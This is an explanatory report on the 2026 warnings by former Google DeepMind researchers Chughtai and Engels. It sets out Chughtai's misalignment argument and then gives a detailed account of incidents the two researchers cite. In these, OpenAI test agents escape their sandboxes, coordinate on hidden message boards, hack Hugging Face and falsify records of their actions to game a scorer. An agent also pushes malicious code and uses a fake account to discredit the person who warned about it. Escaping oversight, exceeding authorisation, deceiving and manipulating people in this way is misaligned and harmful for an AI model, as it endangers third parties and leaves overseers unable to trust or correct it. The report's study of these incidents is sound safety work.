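# The September 2026 warnings by former Google DeepMind safety researchers Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels

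## The two researchers, the team they left and the order of events

In September 2026, two former safety researchers at Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini AI models, published separate warnings about AI. Bilal Chughtai warned that it could kill everyone, and Josh Engels that it could do immense harm within five years. Both had worked on the company's AGI safety team and had left the company before they posted. Their warnings came within a week of one from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the rival company Anthropic, and news reports tended to cover the three warnings together.

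### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable AI models of the day.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. A weak model that ignores its instructions is mostly a nuisance, but Chughtai and Engels worry about misalignment in highly capable systems. Systems can become that capable by working as agents and through recursive self-improvement. An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, so its errors can be actions as well as bad answers. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces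 more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

### Chughtai, Engels and the AGI safety team

Chughtai, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in July 2026, according to AFP's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026). Tasneem Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, writes that he worked there on AGI safety and alignment research. He entered the field in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in his post he compared the systems of that time with the far more capable ones of 2026. He has since joined BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs training on AI, where he wants to help more people work effectively on reducing catastrophic risk.

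Engels left later, in August, for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Kanchwala, the move surprised some of Engels's friends and family, because he had enjoyed his work at Google DeepMind and had turned down offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The offers matter for how one reads his warning, because he gave up a chance that others were taking. Many people were leaving Google DeepMind that summer for companies that had not yet gone public, and some of them hoped to become very rich.

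Both men had researched interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Engels had also studied how weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones.

The AGI safety team works on severe risks from advanced AI. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on its approach, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose co-authors include the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan, in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, sets out the four kinds of risk that the paper distinguishes:

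- Misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm.
- Misalignment, where the system itself develops harmful behaviour that nobody intended.
- Mistakes, where flaws in design or training lead to unexpected failures.
- Structural risks, which arise from conflicting incentives among companies, countries or several AI systems, so that no single party need be at fault.

Nolan read the company's plan as focusing on misuse and on spotting dangerous capabilities early, though the paper also proposes defences against misalignment. The September 2026 warnings are mostly about misalignment, but they also concern structural risk, because Chughtai asked the companies to slow their race with one another.

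The paper makes Chughtai's warning look less like a break with his former employer than the headlines implied. Seventeen months before he posted, Google DeepMind researchers had written that they expected AGI to carry a potential risk of severe harm, and had listed risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of such harm. They did not specify how AGI might lead to extinction. They found it plausible that powerful AI systems would arrive by 2030, but called themselves "highly uncertain" about timing. Nolan notes that Legg's median forecast for AGI was 2028. Chughtai and the researchers thus both considered catastrophe possible, but he went further on how little time might remain. He also wanted AI companies to coordinate on a pace of development that society could safely absorb.

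Outside experts criticised the 2025 paper. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called it an "admirable effort" but said that much more was needed, since developers were far closer to building superhuman systems than to understanding how to control them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that researchers had defined AGI too loosely for anyone to evaluate the idea scientifically. Google replied that its proposed safeguards fit more than one definition. Khlaaf's objection is strong against forecasts that name a year for AGI but weaker against a warning about harm, because a system could do great damage without meeting anybody's definition.

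### The sequence in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Chughtai leaves Google DeepMind |
| 5 August | Demis Hassabis gives up daily control of Google DeepMind |
| About 22 August | Engels leaves Google DeepMind |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic, and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agrees with him |
| 11 September | The press reports that Engels is joining METR |
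| 12 September | Engels explains his decision on X |
| 14 September | Chughtai publishes his warning on X and LinkedIn |
| 25 September | Robert O'Callahan resigns from Google DeepMind |

### Google DeepMind that summer

The company the two men left was having a bad year. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines. Nolan also reported that in one week in June the company lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of the Gemini project, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees attributed the departures to poaching, frustration at being behind, burnout and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Google responded that people in the industry change jobs regularly and that the model was in testing.

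On 5 August Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had run it since, would become its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over running the unit and now reports to Pichai. Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work", while Hassabis wrote that he was stepping back from operations because he felt AGI was "close at hand" and it was critical to "get the next steps right".

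Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* described a company under pressure from delayed models and departing researchers. It reported that some employees saw the leadership change as a further loss of independence for DeepMind, since Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive. Google did not connect the change with the delays, and it told Nolan that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and its research autonomy.

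Neither Chughtai nor Engels gave this as his reason for leaving. Chughtai had left before the handover. Engels said he liked his job and blamed the whole industry, writing that every AI company was trying to build superintelligence.

Alex Turner, a third member of the company's safety staff, resigned in June over a deal that Google had signed with the Pentagon in April. He had worked on AI safety there for more than two years. The deal lets the US military use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner described how he had fought the deal from the inside, including at a lunch with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. He also accused powerful people and institutions of dropping their ethical promises under pressure. The reports of what Chughtai and Engels wrote don't mention a specific Google decision they objected to or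 people they had tried to persuade.

### Coxon's resignation

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the second week of September because of Coxon, who had never been part of Chughtai and Engels's team. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The next day, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave.

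The replies Coxon received were harder to discount than warnings from people who had quit and so already broken with their employer. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, wrote "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quoted Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. These judgements carry some weight because they come from informed people, but Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement.

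Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was milder than his posts suggest. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED that the company was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not think it was currently cutting corners on safety. Yet he told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The two remarks are compatible if he meant that competition eventually forces even a company that is careful today to cut corners. Chughtai made a similar point about the race a few days later.

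Coxon's posts also affected when at least one other person spoke. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier and, like Engels, was on his way to METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he had planned to write about the decision at some point, but that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. Engels and Chughtai had also already left their jobs, and both spoke within a week of Coxon. It seems likely that Coxon's example moved them too, though the only evidence for this is the dates.

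### The two posts, and what the headlines did to them

Engels's move was public before he wrote about it on X. On Friday 11 September, citing interviews with NBC News, *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that he and Benton were joining METR to investigate incidents in which AI systems stray from human instructions or intentions. Both men wanted more openness about such incidents.

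His own post followed a day later, although some accounts place it on 13 September because of time zones. X gives each post a number that encodes when it was published, and the number in the link to Engels's post works out to 21:45 UTC on Saturday 12 September. It was already Sunday morning in China, where the technology site IT之家 (IT Home) covered the post that day. Engels wrote that he had left three weeks earlier, which puts his departure at around 22 August. The number on Chughtai's post works out to 20:13 UTC on Monday 14 September, and Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) also dates his warning to that Monday.

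By Tuesday the two posts were being reported as one event. Kanchwala's article had a headline about two Google DeepMind researchers quitting and sounding the alarm, and it opened by reporting that they had "announced their resignation" just days after Coxon. Further down, it mentions that Engels had left three weeks before. Chughtai had been gone for at least six weeks. They left some three weeks or more apart, and neither left in September, though both explained their departures then. Both had decided to leave before Coxon said anything in public, but a reader who knows only the headline will picture a joint walkout in response to him.

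The headline also attached Chughtai's words to both names. According to AFP, Chughtai wrote "I earnestly believe that AI has the potential to kill us all" and added that we might be running out of time to avoid it. Engels's claim was about harm on a very large scale within five years. According to the Chinese translation in IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告：AI风险太高，我们可能没时间了* (2026), he called the probability frighteningly high. According to Kanchwala's summary, he also conceded that it was hard to quantify.

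Chughtai and Engels made different claims. Chughtai described what could happen, without giving a probability or a date. Engels gave a period but no probability. Of the people who spoke up that week, only Hubinger gave both a probability and a time limit for human extinction. An event that killed a great many people but did not wipe out humanity would confirm Engels's warning and leave Chughtai's an open question.

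Robert O'Callahan did resign from Google DeepMind in September, on the 25th, eleven days after Chughtai's post. His reasons reopened the question of whether people who worry about AI should leave such companies or stay.

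## Chughtai's argument that AI could kill everyone

The line that AI "has the potential to kill us all" made the headlines, but it was the conclusion of a longer argument. According to Kanchwala, AFP and Reuters, who each report parts of his post, Chughtai, a mathematician by training, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI systems have become far more capable since early 2022, when he began working in the field.
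2. If this continues, companies may build superintelligence, and may do so soon.
3. Researchers understand very little about how to train an AI system so that it reliably wants what people want.
4. A misaligned superintelligence could escape human control and leave humanity permanently disempowered or dead.
5. Capabilities are improving much faster than the understanding of alignment, so researchers are "not on track to solve alignment in time".

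The claim that superintelligence may come soon is partly inferred, because the press quoted no date from Chughtai. But his fear of running out of time makes little sense unless he thinks superintelligence could arrive within years.

The only direct observation in Chughtai's argument is that AI has become more capable since 2022. His claims that researchers understand little about alignment and that it lags far behind capability are expert judgements about the present. His other claims are forecasts, and the most important one is about a kind of system that nobody has built.

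The reports disagree about what Chughtai concluded from a July incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In AFP's account, he took it as proof that AI can already "escape our control" and act in ways that may lead to the "permanent disempowerment or death of humanity". In Kanchwala's, he took it as a sign of what could happen if a future superintelligence were misaligned. Kanchwala's version is more plausible because it fits the rest of Chughtai's argument. A claim that current systems could end humanity would also be much harder to defend. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

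The phrase "disempowerment or death" is also broader than the headlines, because disempowerment would mean that people survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future.

Chughtai made two claims of different strength. The weaker one, that AI "has the potential" to kill everyone, would be true even if the chance were one in a thousand. The stronger one, "not on track", is about where things are heading unless something changes, and Chughtai called himself extremely concerned by the technology's "default trajectory". A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction might justify some precautions, but it is much easier to argue for slowing a whole industry if disaster is the default outcome.

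### From today's systems to superintelligence

A sceptic can accept that AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026 and still doubt that it will go far beyond human ability. Many technologies improve quickly and then level off.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) answer that AI's abilities need not stop at the human level. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. They point out that once people have found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better, faster and on a larger scale than people. Their example is the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

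Go is a favourable example, though, because its fixed rules and clear winner let a program improve by playing itself millions of times. Nobody can practise running a company or a war like that. The Go result is good evidence that progress need not stop at the human level, but poor evidence about how fast AI will improve at tasks where success is harder to define.

Others share Chughtai's view on timing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects recursive self-improvement within a few years based on internal results, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. Bensinger and colleagues said in 2025 that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

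Most such forecasts come from people in or close to the industry. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that technology leaders promote a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. This objection fits executives better than Chughtai, who had left his company and, since he asks developers to slow down, evidently doesn't think their schedule is inevitable. Still, he formed his view of how near superintelligence is while working in the industry, so it does not independently confirm what his former colleagues and competitors believe.

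Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) cautioned that even rapid progress inside the labs could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies must redesign their work and governments must develop expertise. That is a good reason to expect the economic effects to come late. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because a system that had broken out of a company's computers would not have to wait for other companies to reorganise. Slow adoption would still help somewhat, because fewer factories, power stations and laboratories would be within the system's reach.

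### Making a system want what people want

The basic difficulty is supervision. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, explains that current alignment techniques rely on people to supervise the model, and that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably.

In a common form of such training, people rate a model's outputs, and the training strengthens whatever earns a high rating. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a system far more capable than its raters designs a drug or writes a million lines of code, the raters cannot check the work properly, so they reward what looks right to them. A system whose goal is to help could then earn the same scores as one whose only goal is high ratings, and the developers could not tell from the scores which one they had built.

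Getting AI to understand human values, one part of the alignment problem, has turned out to be easier than researchers once feared. As late as 2019, prominent researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether it could ever be done, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The dominant method then was trial and error in simulated environments, which has little in common with human thinking. Language models instead learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can explain in detail what people care about. Some researchers now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment.

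Transformer rejects that conclusion, and there is reason to be cautious about it because a system can understand what people want without being disposed to do it. Fraudsters, for example, often understand their victims well. The progress since 2019 counts against an older fear that AI would do harm because it could not grasp what people meant. It counts much less against Chughtai's worry, which was about what systems reliably want.

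Chughtai's former employer has had researchers on both sides of this question. In *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team wrote that getting an AI to prioritise the intended goals did not seem hard as a purely computer science problem. A critic objected that MIRI had worked on the problem for two decades without solving it. The researcher replied that MIRI had failed partly because it was wrong. MIRI's record is weak evidence that the problem is hard, since much of its work predates modern language models. But the researcher's confidence also goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has tried the methods that work on today's models on a superintelligence.

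The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with quite alien motivations could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the best-known case that AI would cause human extinction. If Carlsmith is right, developers don't need to give a system thoroughly good values, provided that it behaves well in the situations where bad behaviour would be disastrous.

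This makes the standard much easier to meet, and it is probably the best reply to the idea that anything short of perfect alignment is fatal. But one of the situations that matter is a real opportunity to take control, and developers cannot safely give a system that opportunity to see what it does. They can simulate it, but a capable system might recognise the simulation, and the first real test might come only after the company has deployed the system.

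### How misalignment could lead to extinction

Many badly designed products never kill anyone. Bensinger and colleagues make three claims to explain why a misaligned superintelligence would be so much worse than an unreliable one: a superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and to pursue the wrong goals, and building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

The usual argument for why wrong goals would make an AI dangerous is that almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and freedom of action, and that an AI cannot pursue its goal once somebody has switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if its developers had not given it a desire for power or survival. People would be in its way whether or not it hated them, because they can switch it off and because they use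 resources that it could put to other purposes.

According to Axios, researchers worry that a rogue AI might, for example, evade oversight, copy itself, develop biological or chemical weapons, or attack the infrastructure people depend on. It would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and getting access to real-world systems.

Researchers at DeepMind took this part of the argument seriously years before Chughtai's post. In 2022, members of its alignment team rated Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster and published the results as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The points they agreed with most included the claims that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that some problems appear only in dangerous settings. But they often agreed with an argument as stated and disagreed about how severe its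 implications were. One can consistently believe that a misaligned superintelligence could take over and that developers will probably avoid building one.

Critics outside the companies more often attack the assumption that the system would have goals at all. Brown (2026), in *Screaming in a windowless van*, passes on a version of this objection from a blogger with experience of AI. Systems like those that mastered chess and Go learned through millions of trials which actions brought them closer to a goal, so one could reasonably speak of what they wanted. The classic story of an AI that turns everything into paperclips imagines a system of this type. In Brown's telling, the leaders of AI companies formed their ideas about AI from science fiction and from those earlier systems, and language models work differently. (Brown does think AI threatens civilisation, but not because it will become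 superhumanly intelligent.)

Companies now train models to complete tasks as well as to continue text, and run them as agents that keep working towards an objective. This weakens the objection, which would be strong if companies only trained models to continue text. Cheung argues in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* that we can predict an agent's behaviour by describing what it wants, without assuming that it resembles a person in any other way. Cheung also warns against assuming that an AI won't go to great lengths for a stupid test just because a human wouldn't. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are hard to describe without using "want" in something like this sense.

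But pursuing an objective too hard during a test is very different from seeking lasting power over the world. A system could take a few forbidden shortcuts to finish a particular task and then stop. Developers could also train systems to accept shutdown, or limit how long they run and what they can reach. The evidence so far shows that language models can pursue goals in harmful ways, but not that a superintelligence would have the kind of open-ended goal that makes taking control worthwhile. This step depends more on theory than any other step in the argument.

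Even an AI takeover would not necessarily lead to extinction. Once in control, the system might have no further reason to kill people, or might place some small value on their survival. Chughtai's wording allows for this, since he named permanent disempowerment as well as death.

### Whether alignment can keep up

"Frontier AI capabilities are improving much faster than our understanding of AI alignment," Chughtai wrote. Few people were better placed to judge, but this is still a judgement, because capabilities and understanding can't be measured in the same unit. Researchers can count the tasks a model completes, but they have no comparable score for how well they understand its motives. The gap in effort was easier to see, at least in the past. The 2023 essay on alignment cited an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and compared it with 30,000 attendees at a single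 machine learning conference.

The comparison of speeds also leaves out how hard alignment is. Alignment research could advance more slowly than capability and still be good enough when superintelligence arrives, if the problem turns out to be fairly easy, or it could advance faster and still be too late. The difference in speed therefore doesn't support the claim "not on track to solve alignment in time" on its own. That claim also requires a view of how hard the problem is, which Carlsmith and MIRI disagree about.

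There are good reasons to think the two advance together to some extent. More capable models gave researchers something concrete to study, and *How hard a problem is alignment*, a 2026 survey of the field, finds that much of the progress came in the last four or five years, as the field grew and turned to language models. Its author was still not reassured that the work would be done in time. Developers can also learn from failures such as a chatbot misbehaving in public, just as engineers build the next bridge differently after one collapses.

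AI might even do much of the safety work. Carlsmith hopes people can make AI systems safe enough to work on safety, including on making the next generation safe. If so, the capability gains that worry Chughtai would also speed up the understanding he finds lacking.

This helps only to the extent that people can check the results. They can run an experiment that an AI proposes or test a monitoring tool that it wrote. It would be harder to check an AI's argument that a much more capable successor is safe, especially if the AI making the argument might itself be misaligned. Learning from failure is also limited, because people must survive the failure and still be able to correct it. Both approaches are likely to work well for a while, but they may stop working just as the systems become dangerous.

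### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation makes it easier to see what "running out of time" means. The numbers below are invented and are nobody's estimate. Suppose that the chance of someone building superintelligence in the next ten years is 0.5. If someone builds it, the chance that it is misaligned is 0.4. If it is misaligned, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5. The chance of such a catastrophe is then:

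0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

If better alignment research halves the middle number, the risk falls from 10% to 5% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05).

Suppose researchers would need eight years to lower the middle number from 0.4 to 0.2. If a company builds superintelligence in year three, most of that work is still undone and the number is close to 0.4, whereas by year nine it is 0.2. Running out of time means that superintelligence arrives while the number is still high. A slowdown helps by delaying that arrival, which gives researchers more time to lower the number.

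A slowdown would also make it less likely that anyone builds superintelligence within the ten years. Cutting that probability from 0.5 to 0.25 also gives a risk of 0.05. This figure can be misleading, though, because someone may still build it later. If somebody is certain to build it eventually and alignment never improves, the long-run risk is 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, however long the delay. Waiting lowers that risk only if people use the time to improve alignment or get better at containing a misaligned system, which would lower the final 0.5.

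In the same calculation, the risk depends on which companies slow down. If the careful companies pause and a careless one gets there first, the chance of misalignment might rise to 0.6, which would raise the ten-year risk to 0.15.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. An optimist who chose 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 would get about 1%, and a pessimist who chose 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 would get about 45%. Real estimates differ even more. Axios reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the risk at 99.99%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25% and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, while LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". The estimates also don't all cover the same outcomes, since some people count only extinction as doom and others include the collapse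 of civilisation or a loss of control.

In the parts of his post that the press quoted, Chughtai gave no probability that AI would kill everyone. That was reasonable, because such estimates have little evidence behind them, but it makes it hard to know how much delay he would consider worthwhile.

### A slower race

Chughtai asked AI companies to slow their competition, be more transparent, and coordinate on how fast they develop AI. According to Reuters, he wanted to end what he called a "manic race" and "pace AI development to a speed that society can handle", so that people can deal with new risks before they cause extreme harm.

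Coordination is the most important of these requests and the hardest to meet. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead to rivals that may be less careful. Pachocki of OpenAI holds a similar view. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where necessary, but that it could not solve the problem alone and enforcing formal safety standards would require international coordination.

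The obstacles are considerable. Investors are pressing the leading companies to build quickly, and companies in China and elsewhere are developing powerful models, some of which anyone can download. An agreement among a few American companies would therefore gain some time, but perhaps not much. It would also delay any benefits from the technology, including the help that more capable models might give to alignment research.

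Transparency is easier than agreeing on a pace, because a company can start without waiting for its rivals. If companies published more about their incidents and safety tests, outsiders could better judge whether alignment is falling behind, without relying on the word of people like Chughtai. Publishing training methods, however, could help competitors catch up and speed up the race. The press reports of his post do not specify what he wanted companies to disclose or who would enforce an agreed pace.

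Chughtai still thought humanity could navigate AI safely if companies coordinated. Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI, by contrast, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding, and think only a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Chughtai's requests are milder, and they make most sense if researchers can solve alignment given more time.

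## The Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents they cite

Chughtai and Engels supported their warnings by citing things AI agents had already done. The best documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a website where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. Chughtai named it in his post. Engels said more generally that AI systems had recently colluded, broken into companies, hidden what they were doing and manipulated people.

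### What OpenAI had told the agents to do

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. To pass a task, an agent must break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no route to the internet or to other agents. It also switched off safeguards that its public products use, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

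According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part.

That persistence mattered because some of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, but it is hard to know in advance whether a given flaw can be exploited. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score instead of giving up.

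### The message board

The agents' first message to one another dates from 12 May, two months before the break-in. During a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in a store of software packages that many agents used, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way onto the internet.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

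Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported in early August that OpenAI had discovered the messages and shut the operation down. But according to OpenAI's later account, rebuilding the store wiped the messages only as a side effect, and the leaders who handled the crash did not realise that the message board existed.

On 8 July the agents started a new board, this time leaving messages in the names of folders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three researchers work for METR, the nonprofit that Engels joined, and the third works for Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. One agent handed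 out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group.

Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most of these went ahead anyway. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the hacking "clearly unethical".

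### The break-in and its discovery

On 9 July an agent took over a program run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and other agents later used it as a base. The next day an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials that were already exposed online and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines for the first time. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers.

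OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 production servers. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for other services, including Hugging Face's internal messaging system. The harm to customers was small by comparison. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

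Investigators disagree somewhat about the motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and his co-authors, who could read the agents' messages and reasoning, think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating. They had read about ExploitGym online and believed that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag, so they kept looking for a way to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

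Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of its AI-based monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run entirely by AI agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. It had reported the attack to law enforcement. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the material, so staff used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

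On 17 July OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had taken administrator control of part of its research network. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI thus discovered that its agents were responsible by investigating their break-in to its own systems, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It announced its involvement on 21 July.

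Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under American computer crime law. He compared the incident with the Morris worm, a 1988 program that also began as an experiment and spread beyond its author's control. A commenter on his site replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent because OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew the ExploitGym test, shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

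Other changes were meant to last:

- OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more thoroughly and restricting their access to the internet.
- It requires monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing.
- After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
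- New training rewards models for recognising a broken task and then asking for help or stopping.

The monitoring is probably the most useful of these. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI already monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests. The estimate is somewhat generous because OpenAI made it after tuning its tools to the kinds of behaviour in this incident. Monitors may do worse on misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

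The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and his co-authors spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their exact counts deserve some caution, but OpenAI's own account supports the main findings.

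### The reports behind Engels's list

Engels's four examples closely match incidents that became public in the two months before his post, though the press coverage does not link each example to a specific incident.

The Hugging Face agents were an obvious case of collusion, but there were others. Five days before Engels posted, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 472* that another message board used by OpenAI agents had been discovered. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that such communication could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own. He also described a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some agents began to cheat, and others took countermeasures.

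Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have hacked into companies. Anthropic said that its Claude models had accessed three companies during tests, according to a Reuters report from 30 July that is among the sources for Techlore's *OpenAI's Hacking Story Got Worse*.

The best evidence of concealment comes from the METR and Redwood investigation, which found that agents in the Hugging Face incident researched ways to falsify, edit or delete records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer they believed would read the transcripts, which explains their behavior without supposing a plot against OpenAI's staff. But false records also mislead human readers, which is a problem for any safety method that depends on reading what agents did.

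The example of manipulating people almost certainly refers to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. From 25 to 28 July, the institute ran agents based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the testers gave the agents internet access and had turned off the models' safety filters. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances.

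In the most serious of these instances, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into myNetwork, a real open-source project. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the project's maintainer about the code. The agent then posted from a second, fake account to discredit Demir and cover its tracks. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute knew of no harm from any of the 19 instances.

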